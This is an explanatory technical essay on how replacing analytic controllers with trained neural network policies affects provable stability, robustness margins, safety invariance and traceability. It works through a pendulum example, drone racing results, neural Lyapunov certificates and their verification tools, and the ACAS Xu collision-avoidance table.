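# What safety guarantees are lost when learned policies replace analytic controllers

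## What an analytic controller guarantees

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and switches a boiler on or off. For most of the history of automatic control, engineers derived the controller's rule from the physics of the machine, and they often proved that the machine would settle where it should. Now they often train a neural network instead. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) dates the first attempts to the 1960s and attributes the recent surge to faster hardware, free software and networks with many layers. The trained networks often perform better, but they usually come without such a proof, which matters most where a failure could hurt someone.

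The plant is the system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a robot or a chemical process. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with future commands, determines how it will behave. For a swinging pendulum, these numbers are its angle and speed. An analytic controller is a control law that a person derives from a mathematical model of the plant. A learned policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions using parameters set by training.

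Either kind works by feedback, which a Caltech textbook defines as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems that influence each other. The controller acts on the plant, the plant's response changes the next measurement, and that measurement changes the next command. Engineers call this circuit the closed loop, and almost everything worth proving is a property of the whole loop, because a rule that is sensible on its own can work badly inside it. For example, it is sensible to turn a shower tap towards hot when the water is cold, but if the water takes ten seconds to get from the tap to the skin, someone following that rule will get alternately scalding and freezing water.

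### A pendulum that stands on its end

Take a rod with a weight at the top, a hinge at the bottom and a motor in the hinge. Left alone, it falls over. Write θ for the angle from upright, ω for the speed at which the angle changes and u for the motor's torque, and choose units in which mass, length and gravity all equal one. The plant is then

dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = sin θ + u

where sin θ is gravity pulling the rod away from upright. The controller is

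u = −2 sin θ − ω.

*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), the lecture notes of an MIT course, presents the first term as the obvious way to hold a pendulum up, which is to apply twice gravity's torque in the opposite direction. Half of this torque cancels gravity and the other half pulls the pendulum towards the top. The second term, −ω, adds artificial friction. The closed loop then follows dω/dt = −sin θ − ω, the equation of an ordinary hanging pendulum with friction, except that the pendulum is pulled towards the top instead of the bottom.

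Everyone knows what a hanging pendulum with friction does. Proving it is less simple than it looks, because no convenient formula gives the angle as a function of time. Even without friction or a motor the solution needs elliptic integrals. The way round, which goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is to leave the trajectories alone and track one number that behaves like energy. Here that number is

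V = (1 − cos θ) + ω²/2.

V is zero when the rod stands upright and still, and positive at every other state. Its rate of change follows from the chain rule:

dV/dt = ω sin θ + ω · dω/dt = ω sin θ + ω(−sin θ − ω) = −ω².

So V never rises, and it falls whenever the rod is moving. But V stops falling at any instant when the speed is zero, so we still have to rule out the rod getting stuck at a lean. It could stay there only if its acceleration were zero too. At zero speed the acceleration is −sin θ, which is zero only at the top and the very bottom. At any other angle the rod starts moving again at once and V resumes its fall. Tedrake gives the general form of this step as LaSalle's theorem, which states that the system converges to the largest invariant set on which V has stopped changing. An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside.

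At the bottom, V = 2. A rod that starts with V below 2 can never get there, because V cannot increase, so it must come to rest upright, the only other resting position. If released at rest, the rod returns from any angle short of straight down. If pushed from upright, it returns as long as the push gives it a speed below 2. No number of simulations could prove this for every starting state in the region, because each run covers only one.

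V is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that falls along every trajectory. The region V < 2 lies inside the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system is sure to return to its target. Lyapunov arguments commonly underestimate the region of attraction, and this one does too. A rod that starts too fast to satisfy V < 2 will swing past the bottom, lose speed to the artificial friction and nearly always end upright after a turn or two, but this V does not prove it.

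Stability comes in grades. In the weakest sense, a system that starts near its target stays near it. Asymptotic stability means it also converges to the target over time, and exponential stability means it converges at a known rate. The pendulum has all three close to upright, where its wobble shrinks roughly as e^(−t/2).

### How wrong the model can be

These guarantees apply to the mathematical model, and real hardware can differ from it. A motor may be weaker than its data sheet, and a computer takes time to calculate each command. Engineers use stability margins to measure how much error in gain, phase or delay the closed loop tolerates before it becomes unstable.

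Gain error is the easiest to analyze. Suppose the motor delivers k times the torque the law specifies. The closed loop becomes dω/dt = −(2k − 1) sin θ − kω, and for every k above one half the earlier proof still works with (2k − 1)(1 − cos θ) + ω²/2 in place of V. When k is below one half, the motor's torque is too weak to overcome gravity and the rod falls. The guarantee therefore holds even if the motor delivers ten times the specified torque, but fails if it loses half.

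For small angles, sin θ is nearly θ and the loop is linear, so a steady oscillation fed into it comes back at the same frequency, with a different size and a lag. The loop can become unstable at a frequency where the returned oscillation is as large as the original and arrives just late enough to reinforce it. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that would cause this. For the pendulum, the loop's transfer function, which describes its response at each frequency, is L(s) = (s + 2)/(s² − 1). Its magnitude is one at 1.14 radians per time unit, where the phase is 29.7 degrees from the critical value, so the phase margin is 29.7 degrees, or 0.519 radians. Because a pure delay produces a lag proportional to frequency, the tolerable delay is 0.519 divided by 1.14, or about 0.45 time units. For a rod one metre long, that is roughly a seventh of a second.

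*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives typical requirements for these margins as 6 decibels of gain in either direction, which means halving or doubling, and 45 degrees of phase. The pendulum exactly meets the gain requirement but falls a third short of the phase requirement, so a controller with a complete proof of stability can still fail an ordinary design review.

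The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a well-known family of controllers, would have passed. An LQR is the feedback law that minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort for a linear plant. The regulator was so attractive because its standard form guarantees a gain margin from one half to infinity and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, whatever weights the designer picks. In *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström list these margins among the reasons for its popularity. For the pendulum, the LQR that puts all the weight on effort is u = −2θ − 2ω, which is the small-angle version of the earlier law with the friction doubled. Its phase margin is exactly 60 degrees and its delay margin is 0.60 time units. Every other LQR for this pendulum has at least as much friction, so the original law is not optimal for any choice of weights.

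Classical margins can still overstate a design's robustness, because they vary gain or phase one at a time, while real plants vary in both at once. Cutting the pendulum's gain by a quarter, which is well inside its gain margin, reduces the phase margin from 30 degrees to 21. Seiler and colleagues give a worse example, a loop with 45 degrees of phase margin and a gain range from 0.2 to 2.1 that a small combined error makes unstable. They argue that hand-drawn designs rarely had this problem because the controllers were too simple, whereas a computer that optimises over a rich class of controllers can improve both classical margins while making the combined one worse. Their paper is about conventional design software, but the warning applies fairly strongly to neural networks, since few classes of controller are richer.

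### Safety, and the reason for each line of code

A controller that is guaranteed to return the rod to upright can still let it hit something on the way. Suppose a shelf stands beside the pendulum, so the rod must never lean more than 60 degrees. V is 0.5 when the rod is at rest at 60 degrees, and larger if it is moving at that angle. Since V never rises, a rod that starts with V below 0.5 never reaches the shelf. The set V < 0.5 is therefore invariant and contains no collisions, which is what control engineers usually mean when they call a system provably safe. A rod that starts at 50 degrees, moving outwards at speed 1, has a V of about 0.86. That is well within the region where the stability proof holds, and the rod does return to upright, but it first swings out to about 69 degrees and hits the shelf.

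Tedrake describes barrier functions, which are used only to show that a system stays out of its failure states. A barrier function satisfies a similar condition, that its value never rises, but it doesn't guarantee that the system settles anywhere. For a car, avoiding failure states matters more than settling at a point of rest.

The remaining guarantee is that the program is traceable. Each term of u = −2 sin θ − ω has a purpose that someone can write down. The first overcomes gravity, and the second removes energy. An auditor can trace each written requirement to a term, the term to a line of code, and that line to the test that exercises it. Aviation software rules call for this kind of traceability. Traceability does not ensure that the physics is right. If the designer had written ½ instead of 2, every line would still trace to a document, but the rod would fall over.

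Stability, margin, invariance and traceability are separate guarantees, and an analytic controller can have any of them without the others. When a learned policy replaces the controller, it helps to consider each guarantee separately, because each has different substitutes, and these vary in quality.

### Where the proofs stop

Everything proved so far holds for a rod with an unlimited, instantaneous motor and perfect knowledge of angle and speed. None of these exists.

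Within the region V < 2, the control law requires torques up to about 3.5 times the maximum torque from gravity. If the motor can supply only half of gravity's maximum torque, a rod at rest more than 30 degrees from upright will fall, whatever torque the law prescribes. This limit is called actuator saturation. The rod may still get up again by swinging back and forth to gain energy, as Tedrake shows, but that requires a different control law and a different proof. Motor lag can also void the guarantee. If torque builds up gradually, with a time constant above half a time unit, the linearised pendulum is unstable. An analysis based on V misses this instability because V has no term for the motor's internal state.

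Designers can extend a proof to cover modelling errors that they can bound. Tedrake's example is the one-variable system dx/dt = −x + αx³. If α is known to be 1, every state between −1 and 1 returns to zero. If α might lie anywhere from 0.75 to 1.5, a single Lyapunov function can still cover all the cases, but the proven region shrinks to about 0.82 on either side of zero. This works only if the designer has identified α as uncertain. Measurements from many hard disk drives, which Seiler and colleagues reproduce, follow the simple design model closely at low frequencies but scatter widely at higher ones, so a phase margin that is ample for a slow controller may not protect a fast one on the same disk.

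The most famous limit arises when the controller can't measure the full state. The pendulum law uses the speed ω, but many machines measure only positions, so a second algorithm has to estimate the missing values from noisy readings and a model of the plant. The usual choice is the Kalman filter, which is optimal for linear plants with a standard kind of random noise. Combining it with a linear-quadratic regulator gives the LQG regulator, which is optimal as a whole. However, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination has no guaranteed stability margins, so the linear-quadratic regulator's 60-degree guarantee is lost.

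The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one measurement, in which the true control gain differs from the gain in the filter's model. With unit weights on the cost and the noise, a gain error of about 6 per cent makes the loop unstable. With both weights at 60, one per cent is enough, and raising them further can make the tolerance arbitrarily small. Doyle advised designers to check the margins of each design individually, as practitioners of the older methods had always done. The controller was fully analytic, but the guarantee covered only the regulator with perfect information and no longer held once the filter was added.

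Learned policies should therefore be compared against a weaker guarantee than the pendulum example suggests. Everett points out that even where designers have tools to prove stability and robustness, a gap usually remains between the model and the deployed system. An analytic controller offers a proof about a model that someone can inspect and, sometimes, a measured allowance for errors in that model.

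### Why engineers switched to learning

Drone racing shows how that allowance can be a disadvantage. The drone must pass a series of gates in order and in the least time, so it has to fly at the limit of its motors. There, the actuators saturate, simple models don't capture the air flow, and no spare torque is left for corrections. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of analytic controller on this task with a neural network trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward.

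Both analytic methods use optimal control, which means they use a model of the drone to search for the commands that minimise a cost function. "Trajectory tracking" computes the fastest possible flight beforehand, which takes hours, then follows it with a controller that re-plans a short stretch ahead at every step. "Contouring control" follows a path and chooses the timing along it. The researchers optimised all three controllers on the same simple model, then flew them on that model with added disturbances, on a simulator with detailed aerodynamics, and on a physical drone.

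| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 44% of runs succeeded, 4.92 s a lap | 76%, 5.03 s | 100%, 5.14 s |
| Detailed simulator | 0% | 20%, 5.34 s | 100%, 5.26 s |
| Physical drone | 0% | 50%, 5.54 s | 85%, 5.35 s |

Trajectory tracking had the best lap time on its own model but crashed the real drone right after launch. A time-optimal plan uses all available thrust, so none is left to correct even the smallest deviation.

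Song and colleagues found that the learned policy's advantage came from its objective rather than from better optimisation. When they trained a network to follow the same reference trajectory under the same cost, it tracked worse than the analytic controller, and both failed once the dynamics differed from the model. The network did better when they rewarded it for progress towards the next gate instead. Such a policy has no reference trajectory to return to after a disturbance, so it heads for the gate from wherever it is, and it learns to leave room at the edges. Optimal control could not use this objective directly, because its solvers need smoother and better-behaved costs. Varying the simulated drone's parameters during training, a technique called domain randomisation, made the policy even more robust.

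The analytic controllers in this comparison failed at full thrust. In earlier work that the paper cites, trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit had completed every run on a real drone at 6.12 seconds a lap, and a hand-tuned contouring controller had averaged 5.8 seconds. Engineers had in effect been giving up speed for reliability, and the learned policy reduced how much they had to give up. The switch did not sacrifice a proof like the pendulum's, because stability theory already did not easily cover re-planning controllers for a drone with nonlinear dynamics and constraints. On a more powerful drone, the learned policy completed all 15 laps, with peaks of 108 km/h and over 12 g. In June 2022 it beat three professional pilots, with help from a motion-capture system that reported its position almost perfectly.

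Later systems have removed more of the analytic parts. Swift, which beat champion pilots head to head in 2022, still sent its network's output to a conventional inner loop that turned desired rotation rates into motor speeds. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) removed that loop as well. Its network, three layers of 64 neurons, sets the motors directly 500 times a second. In April 2025 it won an independently organised race in Abu Dhabi against three human world champions, using one camera and the drone's own motion sensors. *SkyDreamer* (2025) also removes the separate state estimator, mapping camera images to actions.

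Human pilots can still beat autonomous drones, as the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim did in a best-of-nine final in January 2026 (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). According to Bernama, the drone lost the last race because it hit a gate and did not recover.

MonoRace, by Bahnam and colleagues, reports none of the four guarantees. The connections between its network's hidden layers alone have more than 8,000 weights, and no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. The evidence for reliability is a count of successful flights. The most reliable network succeeded in 88.4 per cent of 43 flights, and most of the failures were due to hardware or development work. The network that won the time trial finished five of its seven flights. Both crashes happened when hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit and the position estimate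 became inaccurate. The fix was a conventional one, in which the estimator uses accelerations predicted by a physical model of the drone whenever the sensor saturates. All three flights with that correction succeeded.

The drone networks' closest equivalent to a margin is a simulation test with randomised parameters. The developers varied every parameter of the simulated drone by up to 30 per cent and flew each network 100 times, and about nine runs in ten succeeded. The pendulum's gain margin covers every factor above one half, including untested ones, whereas the drone's success rate covers only a sample of simulated flights. The simulated crash rates were also a poor guide to the real ones, because the simulator left out the vision system's errors.

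## Pendulum and quadrotor: proving a neural network controller stable

Researchers can prove that a neural network controller is stable, but so far only for small machines and small networks. The pendulum illustrates how the stability proof for an analytic controller fails when a network replaces that controller.

Suppose someone trains a network to copy the control law u = −2 sin θ − ω, and the copy is a good one. At every state its torque is within a small amount e of the original. Write ε for the actual error at a given state, which lies somewhere between −e and e. The closed loop becomes dω/dt = −sin θ − ω + ε, and the derivative of V gains one term, speed times error:

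dV/dt = −ω² + ωε.

The earlier proof required that V never rise. Now V can rise whenever the rod's speed is below e, because ωε can then exceed ω². LaSalle's theorem no longer applies, so the argument that the rod cannot get stuck at a lean fails.

The rod can get stuck even if the network's output is always within e = 0.1 of a law that provably works, where 0.1 is a tenth of gravity's maximum torque. If the network always pushes 0.1 too hard in one direction, the rod comes to rest where sin θ = 0.1, a lean of 5.7 degrees. If the error instead equals ω at speeds below 0.1, it cancels the artificial friction, and a rod that starts close to upright swings back and forth forever.

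A better Lyapunov function recovers part of the guarantee. Take

W = 1.5(1 − cos θ) + ω²/2 + ½ω sin θ

and write r for the square root of ω² + sin²θ, which near the top measures the distance from upright. The chain rule then gives

dW/dt ≤ −r²/2 + 1.12 e r.

When e is 0.1, W falls wherever r is above 0.224, so a rod released at rest at any angle up to 165 degrees from upright ends up within 16 degrees of upright and stays there. Control engineers call this ultimate boundedness. It is weaker than convergence but would be enough for many machines.

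Full convergence returns if the error shrinks near the target. If ε is never larger than 0.44 times r, W falls at every state except the two resting positions. This requires at least that the network output exactly the right command at the target. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, ensure this by subtracting the network's output at the target from its output at every state. They point out that two earlier methods, including the 2019 work by Chang, Roohi and Gao on which much of this field builds, mishandled the condition, so the target was not a resting point and the claimed convergence was unsound.

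All this assumes that e is known. Testing the network gives only the largest error among the tested states, which may be smaller than e. Also, a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually isn't a copy of any known control law, so there is no V to start from.

### Training the certificate along with the controller

The usual approach is to train a second network to serve as V. An optimiser adjusts both networks to reduce a penalty summed over the sampled states where V fails to fall. Once the penalty reaches zero, V falls at every sampled state. A verifier then searches the whole region for states where V does not fall. Any it finds go into the training data, and training and verification repeat until the verifier can show that none are left.

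Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) apply this approach to a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. The Lyapunov function V must decrease at each 0.05-second time step. Training from random weights often fails, so they first train the controller to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator, then fit V to that controller. They then train the two together, using a gradient search to find new counterexamples every ten passes. To verify the result, they divide the region into boxes and compute an upper bound on the change in V for each box, where a negative bound proves that V decreases throughout the box.

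The controller has 177 parameters, and V has a little over 300. When V was an ordinary network, the pendulum needed about five rounds of the loop on average. Architectures that only guaranteed a positive V away from the target did no better, needing roughly five to nine rounds. A design that also keeps V between two fixed quadratic functions needed one round, but a run still took about four minutes, as it did with the ordinary network.

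Whether a neural or a quadratic V certifies a larger area depends on the system. On the pendulum, the best neural design certified on average 2.5 times the area that a quadratic V did, but on the path-following vehicle, the quadratic V's area was 2.3 times as large as the neural one's.

Most of these certificates exclude a small region around the target. Close to the target the decrease in V approaches zero, and a verifier with finite precision can't tell a tiny decrease from a tiny increase. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave out a small neighbourhood of the target and acknowledge that they have not proved convergence to the target itself. Li and colleagues exclude a set of low V, which trajectories enter and then cannot leave. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, describe a method that covers the whole region, using a solver outside a small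 ball around the target and a classical linearised analysis inside it.

### Two ways to check every state

One kind of verifier is a constraint solver. The user gives it the opposite of the desired property, for example "there is a state in this region where V does not fall", and it searches for a solution. Hu and colleagues explain that if the solver finds that no solution exists, this proves the property holds throughout the region. The solver dReal, for years the usual choice for this work, computes with intervals of numbers, so it can handle the sines in a pendulum's equations and the smooth curves in many networks. However, it is slow and works only over a bounded region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use a different constraint solver, which represents each neuron's on or off state as an integer variable.

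The other kind, bound propagation, pushes a whole box of states through the network at once. A small case is easy to do by hand. The following network has two neurons and reproduces the small-angle law −2θ − ω:

u = −ReLU(2θ + ω) + ReLU(−2θ − ω)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Let the angle lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 radians and the speed anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. The claim to prove is that the rod's acceleration, sin θ + u, is negative throughout this box, so that it always points back towards upright.

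The box is centred at θ = 0.3 and ω = 0 and extends 0.1 either way in each variable. The left neuron's input therefore has centre 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and half-width 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The other neuron's input is negative throughout the box, so its output is zero. So u lies between −0.9 and −0.3. Since sin θ is at most 0.389, the acceleration is at most 0.389 − 0.3 = 0.089.

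That bound is not negative, so the attempt fails, although the claim is true. The bound is loose because it combines the strongest gravity, at θ = 0.4, with the weakest torque, at θ = 0.2, and no single state has both. Splitting the box in half at θ = 0.3 and repeating the arithmetic gives upper limits of −0.004 and −0.111 for the two halves, which proves the claim. Carrying a formula through the network instead of a range also proves it, without splitting the box. The left neuron is on everywhere in the box, so u is exactly −2θ − ω. Since sin θ is less than θ, the acceleration is below −θ − ω, which is at most −0.1.

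The verifier alpha,beta-CROWN combines these remedies. It bounds each neuron from above and below with linear formulas, tightens the bounds by optimisation, and splits the problem where they are still too loose, checking thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. Splitting is why large systems take so much computation to verify. Dividing the range of each state variable into ten slices produces 100 boxes for a pendulum, which has two state variables, and a trillion for a machine with twelve.

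### Bigger regions, and what stands behind them

Early certificates often covered only a small area around the target. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the training states were chosen, and use a theorem by Zubov to choose them better. Zubov's version of a Lyapunov function rises to exactly 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction, so its value shows roughly where the edge is. The method draws some training states from inside the current estimate of the region and others from outside it. Random samples would rarely land inside the region, even in four dimensions. For the cartpole, a pole hinged to a moving cart, the final region filled less than one per cent of the training domain. The method also enlarges that domain during training by following simulated trajectories that leave it and come back. This first stage produces a controller that nearly works, and the train-and-verify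 loop then repairs it.

Each system received the strongest check it allowed. "Attacked" in the table means that a gradient search found no violations of the Lyapunov condition. "Sampled" means only that simulated trajectories from random starting states converged. The gains are in average region size, relative to the best earlier method.

| System | State variables | Gain in region size | Check |
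|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2.9 times | Formally verified |
| Double integrator | 2 | 2.3 times | Formally verified |
| Pendulum, strong and weak motor | 2 | 6.0 and 3.8 times | Formally verified |
| Path tracking, high and low input limit | 2 | 5.1 and 5.0 times | Formally verified |
| Cartpole | 4 | 330 times | Formally verified |
| Vertical take-off aircraft in a plane | 6 | 380 times | Attacked |
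| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 150,000 times | Attacked |
| Ducted fan | 6 | No earlier result | Attacked |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | No earlier result | Sampled |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 5 to 150,000 times, but its results include some gains smaller than 5 times. The largest gain is for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose region nobody has formally verified. The authors did prove that one smaller set is invariant for the quadrotor, which took 58 hours of computing.

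They also report that, on systems with two state variables, their extended version of alpha,beta-CROWN is 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. On the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test equation, dReal needed nearly eleven hours and alpha,beta-CROWN four seconds. The gap was smallest on path tracking, where dReal took 114 seconds and alpha,beta-CROWN 3.8, a factor of 30. Verification took far longer on the cartpole, which has four state variables; alpha,beta-CROWN needed 21 hours and dReal returned no answer.

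The evidence for the twelve-variable quadrotor is statistical. More than a million simulated trajectories all converged, which means, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about three starting states in a million fail. But longer gradient searches found states where V rises, so the trained V is not a Lyapunov function. A cartpole experiment suggests that passing the trajectory test is weak evidence that a certificate is valid. When training was stopped after the first stage, every run passed that test but failed both the attack and formal verification.

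### Certifying a policy that already exists

Many policies trained with reinforcement learning have no certificate, and retraining them may be undesirable. They usually come with a value function, which estimates the total future cost from each state. This function seems a natural choice for V because the remaining cost should shrink as the system nears its target.

The value function often fails as a Lyapunov function because reinforcement learning discounts the future. A cost k steps ahead is weighted by γ^k, with γ below 1. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) illustrates the problem with a one-variable plant whose next state is 2x + u and whose cost is x² + u². The optimal policy is stable for every γ above one third, but a standard certificate, the value function plus a correction, proves this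 only for γ above 0.809.

Their solution is to let V rise for a while. They require only that a weighted average of V over the next M steps, with weights that average at least one, be lower than V now. In the example, M = 2 extends the provable range down to 0.623, and larger values of M extend it closer to one third.

This suits a pendulum whose motor supplies only a fifth of gravity's maximum torque, so it has to swing back and forth to gather energy. Long and colleagues took policies from three well-known reinforcement learning algorithms and trained one small network to correct the value function and another to choose the weights. With a 15-step lookahead, the condition held at all 10,000 pendulum states they sampled. With a 20-step lookahead on the cartpole, it held at all one million states tested for two of the policies. The third algorithm's cartpole policy failed from some starting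 states, so they did not certify it.

None of these certificates for existing policies is formally verified. For the pendulum, the condition cannot hold everywhere, at least for a policy whose torque varies continuously with the state. Such a policy swings the rod up clockwise from some starting states and anticlockwise from others, and between the two groups there must be states from which the rod does not swing up at all. Those states may be extremely rare, and none were among the 10,000 samples.

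Long and colleagues obtained formal proofs when they trained the controller and certificate together, with fixed weights and at most three steps of lookahead. Alpha,beta-CROWN verified the results for a pendulum, a path-tracking vehicle and the six-variable quadrotor. Using three steps instead of the ordinary one-step condition doubled the pendulum's certified region, from 43 to 90 in the paper's units, but enlarged the vehicle's and quadrotor's regions by only about a tenth.

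The larger region takes longer to verify and is no longer invariant, because V may rise temporarily and the system may leave the certified set before it settles. A generalised certificate can show that the rod will end upright, but not, by itself, that it will miss the shelf on the way.

### How large a system anyone can verify

Long and colleagues verified a quadrotor of the same size as the one Li and colleagues could not verify, mainly because they modelled time in steps. With discrete steps, the verifier has to compare V at a few successive states. In continuous time, it has to bound the product of V's slope and the plant's rate of change, and linear formulas give loose bounds on products. The discrete proof is easier, but it covers only the instants at which the controller acts, and it applies to the real quadrotor only as far as the stepped model matches the real motion.

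By July 2026, continuous-time proofs had caught up. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses networks with a fixed limit on how steeply the output can change. That limit bounds the curvature of V, so the verifier can evaluate V and its derivatives at the centre of a box and calculate how much they could differ elsewhere in the box. The pendulum took about a second, a six-variable quadrotor took between eight and nine minutes, and a SCARA arm, a type of factory robot with eight state variables here, took nine and a half hours. The proofs hold to a set numerical tolerance, and V had only two layers for the quadrotor and the arm.

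On the quadrotor, dReal had not finished after six hours. Alpha,beta-CROWN ran into numerical errors on most of the decrease conditions, so its speed could not be measured. In the worst case the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and better bounds only make the exponent smaller.

Wei and colleagues also allow for a bounded disturbance, such as a varying external torque on the pendulum. Their proof establishes ultimate boundedness for every disturbance within the bound, as in the hand calculation with e. For the pendulum, a small system, the learned controller's certified region fills 72 to 75 per cent of the state space, against 23 per cent for an analytic controller, the linear-quadratic regulator.

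An engineer can treat errors in the plant model as one more disturbance. The paper notes that the guarantee is then only as strong as the bound on those errors, and that finding the bound is a separate problem. Learning the plant from data doesn't avoid this problem. In the method of Hu and colleagues, a person must list in advance the functions that can appear in the equations of motion.

An annual competition gives a more independent view of what the tools can do, because the organisers run every entry themselves. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. One benchmark tests the Lyapunov stability of a six-variable quadrotor under neural control. In each of its 80 problems, a tool has about half a minute to determine whether V falls throughout a randomly chosen ring of states. Alpha,beta-CROWN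 and a new entrant, Vibecheck, solved all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. Two other tools found some of the counterexamples, but no other tool completed a proof.

The benchmark network has 275 parameters and includes a small neural network that approximates the quadrotor's equations. The alpha,beta-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, used ReLU units throughout so that the tools don't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof about the network therefore applies to an approximation of the drone's equations rather than to the equations themselves. A related benchmark covers certificates that a system stays within safe limits, for control tasks with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Three tools solved all 12 of its problems, six of them with proofs.

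A Lyapunov condition is hard to prove mainly because it has to hold across a whole region of states, with the plant's equations included. The number of parameters matters less. In the same competition, alpha,beta-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but those properties concern small changes to particular images. None of these formal proofs covers a system with more than eight state variables. A drone flying freely in three dimensions has at least twelve, and the network that won in Abu Dhabi has thousands of weights and depends on a camera.

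These tools also have to be correct. When a verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can run the network and confirm it. When it reports that none exists, users mostly have to trust the software, and rounding errors in its arithmetic could make the result wrong. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program could check.

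### Controllers that are stable by construction

Another approach avoids the verifier by restricting the controller so that every possible setting of its weights is stable. The pendulum calculation already contains an example. Take any network N and use the law

u = −2 sin θ − ω + 0.4 r tanh(N).

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the network cannot change the torque by more than 0.4r. That is below the 0.44r that W allows, so the rod converges to upright from every state with W below 3 and |θ| below 180 degrees. This holds whether the network is random, partly trained or fully trained.

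The restriction severely limits what the network can learn, though. For a rod at rest 30 degrees from upright, the analytic part applies a torque of 1, and the network can change it by at most 0.2. Training could return the rod to upright faster or with less energy, but it could not produce a controller that swings the rod up with a weak motor, because the analytic part already requires a strong one.

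Quadratic-constraint methods generalise this idea. The output y of a ReLU or tanh unit always lies between zero and its input v, so y(v − y) is never negative. The designer describes the network's nonlinear units using only this inequality, then looks for a quadratic Lyapunov function that works for all units that satisfy it. This is a convex problem, which standard software solves reliably and without dividing space into boxes. But the proof has to cover every network whose units satisfy the inequality, so the method fails to certify many stable controllers. The plant must also be described as a linear system with simply bounded nonlinearities. Hu and colleagues similarly complain that convex design methods typically limit the controller to linear feedback or a nonlinear law of fixed form.

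For linear plants, stability can be guaranteed with almost no loss of expressiveness. The controller runs a model of the plant, feeds it the same commands as the real plant, and subtracts the predicted measurement from the actual one. If the model is exact, the effect of the commands cancels and the difference contains only outside disturbances. The network receives only this difference, so its actions cannot affect its input and there is no feedback loop through it that could become unstable. The network must still turn bounded inputs into bounded outputs. The Youla parameterisation, a classical result from the 1970s, shows that every stabilising linear controller of a linear plant can take this form. An unstable plant such as the pendulum first needs an ordinary controller to stabilise it.

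This method depends on an accurate model. If the model is wrong, the effects of the network's commands no longer cancel, and the feedback loop that the design had removed returns. The system is still guaranteed to be stable if the network's gain multiplied by the gain of the model error is less than one. With an error of 10 per cent, the network's gain must stay below 10, and with an error of 50 per cent, below 2. The drone racers turned to learning because their models were poor at full thrust, which is where this bound would restrict the network most.

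## Aircraft collision avoidance: a lookup table becomes a neural network

A collision avoidance system only has to keep aircraft apart. It has no equilibrium to steer them toward, so it needs a proof of safety rather than of stability. ACAS Xu is the most studied such system. It is the unmanned-aircraft version of a family of systems intended to succeed TCAS, which large airliners must carry.

The horizontal part of ACAS Xu issues one advisory a second, based on seven inputs. Five describe the encounter as seen from above: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its heading relative to the drone's, and the two speeds. The sixth is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which is zero if they are at the same altitude, and the seventh is the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees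 a second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees a second.

### A table computed in advance

The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities, and assigned penalties to near-collisions and needless alerts. An advisory's score is its immediate penalty plus the average total penalty from the next state onward, assuming the best choices from there. Dynamic programming computes this score for each of the five advisories at every point on a grid of states, and the results are stored in a table. In flight, the software finds the nearest grid point and issues the advisory with the lowest score.

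The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a version with 180 times fewer entries, which still has 120 million grid points and needs over 2 gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers would need something smaller than about 120 megabytes.

This table never came with a proof like the pendulum's. It minimises the expected cost in the designers' model, to the accuracy of the grid, and it accepts some risk of collision in return for fewer alerts. In ten million simulated encounters with noisy sensors, about 1.5 in 10,000 ended in a near mid-air collision. The table's advantage is that it is finite, so a program can check every entry. A lookup also involves almost no arithmetic that could differ between computers. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision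 Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the operational system still uses certified tables. The neural networks are an early prototype, so their failures are not failures of the operational system.

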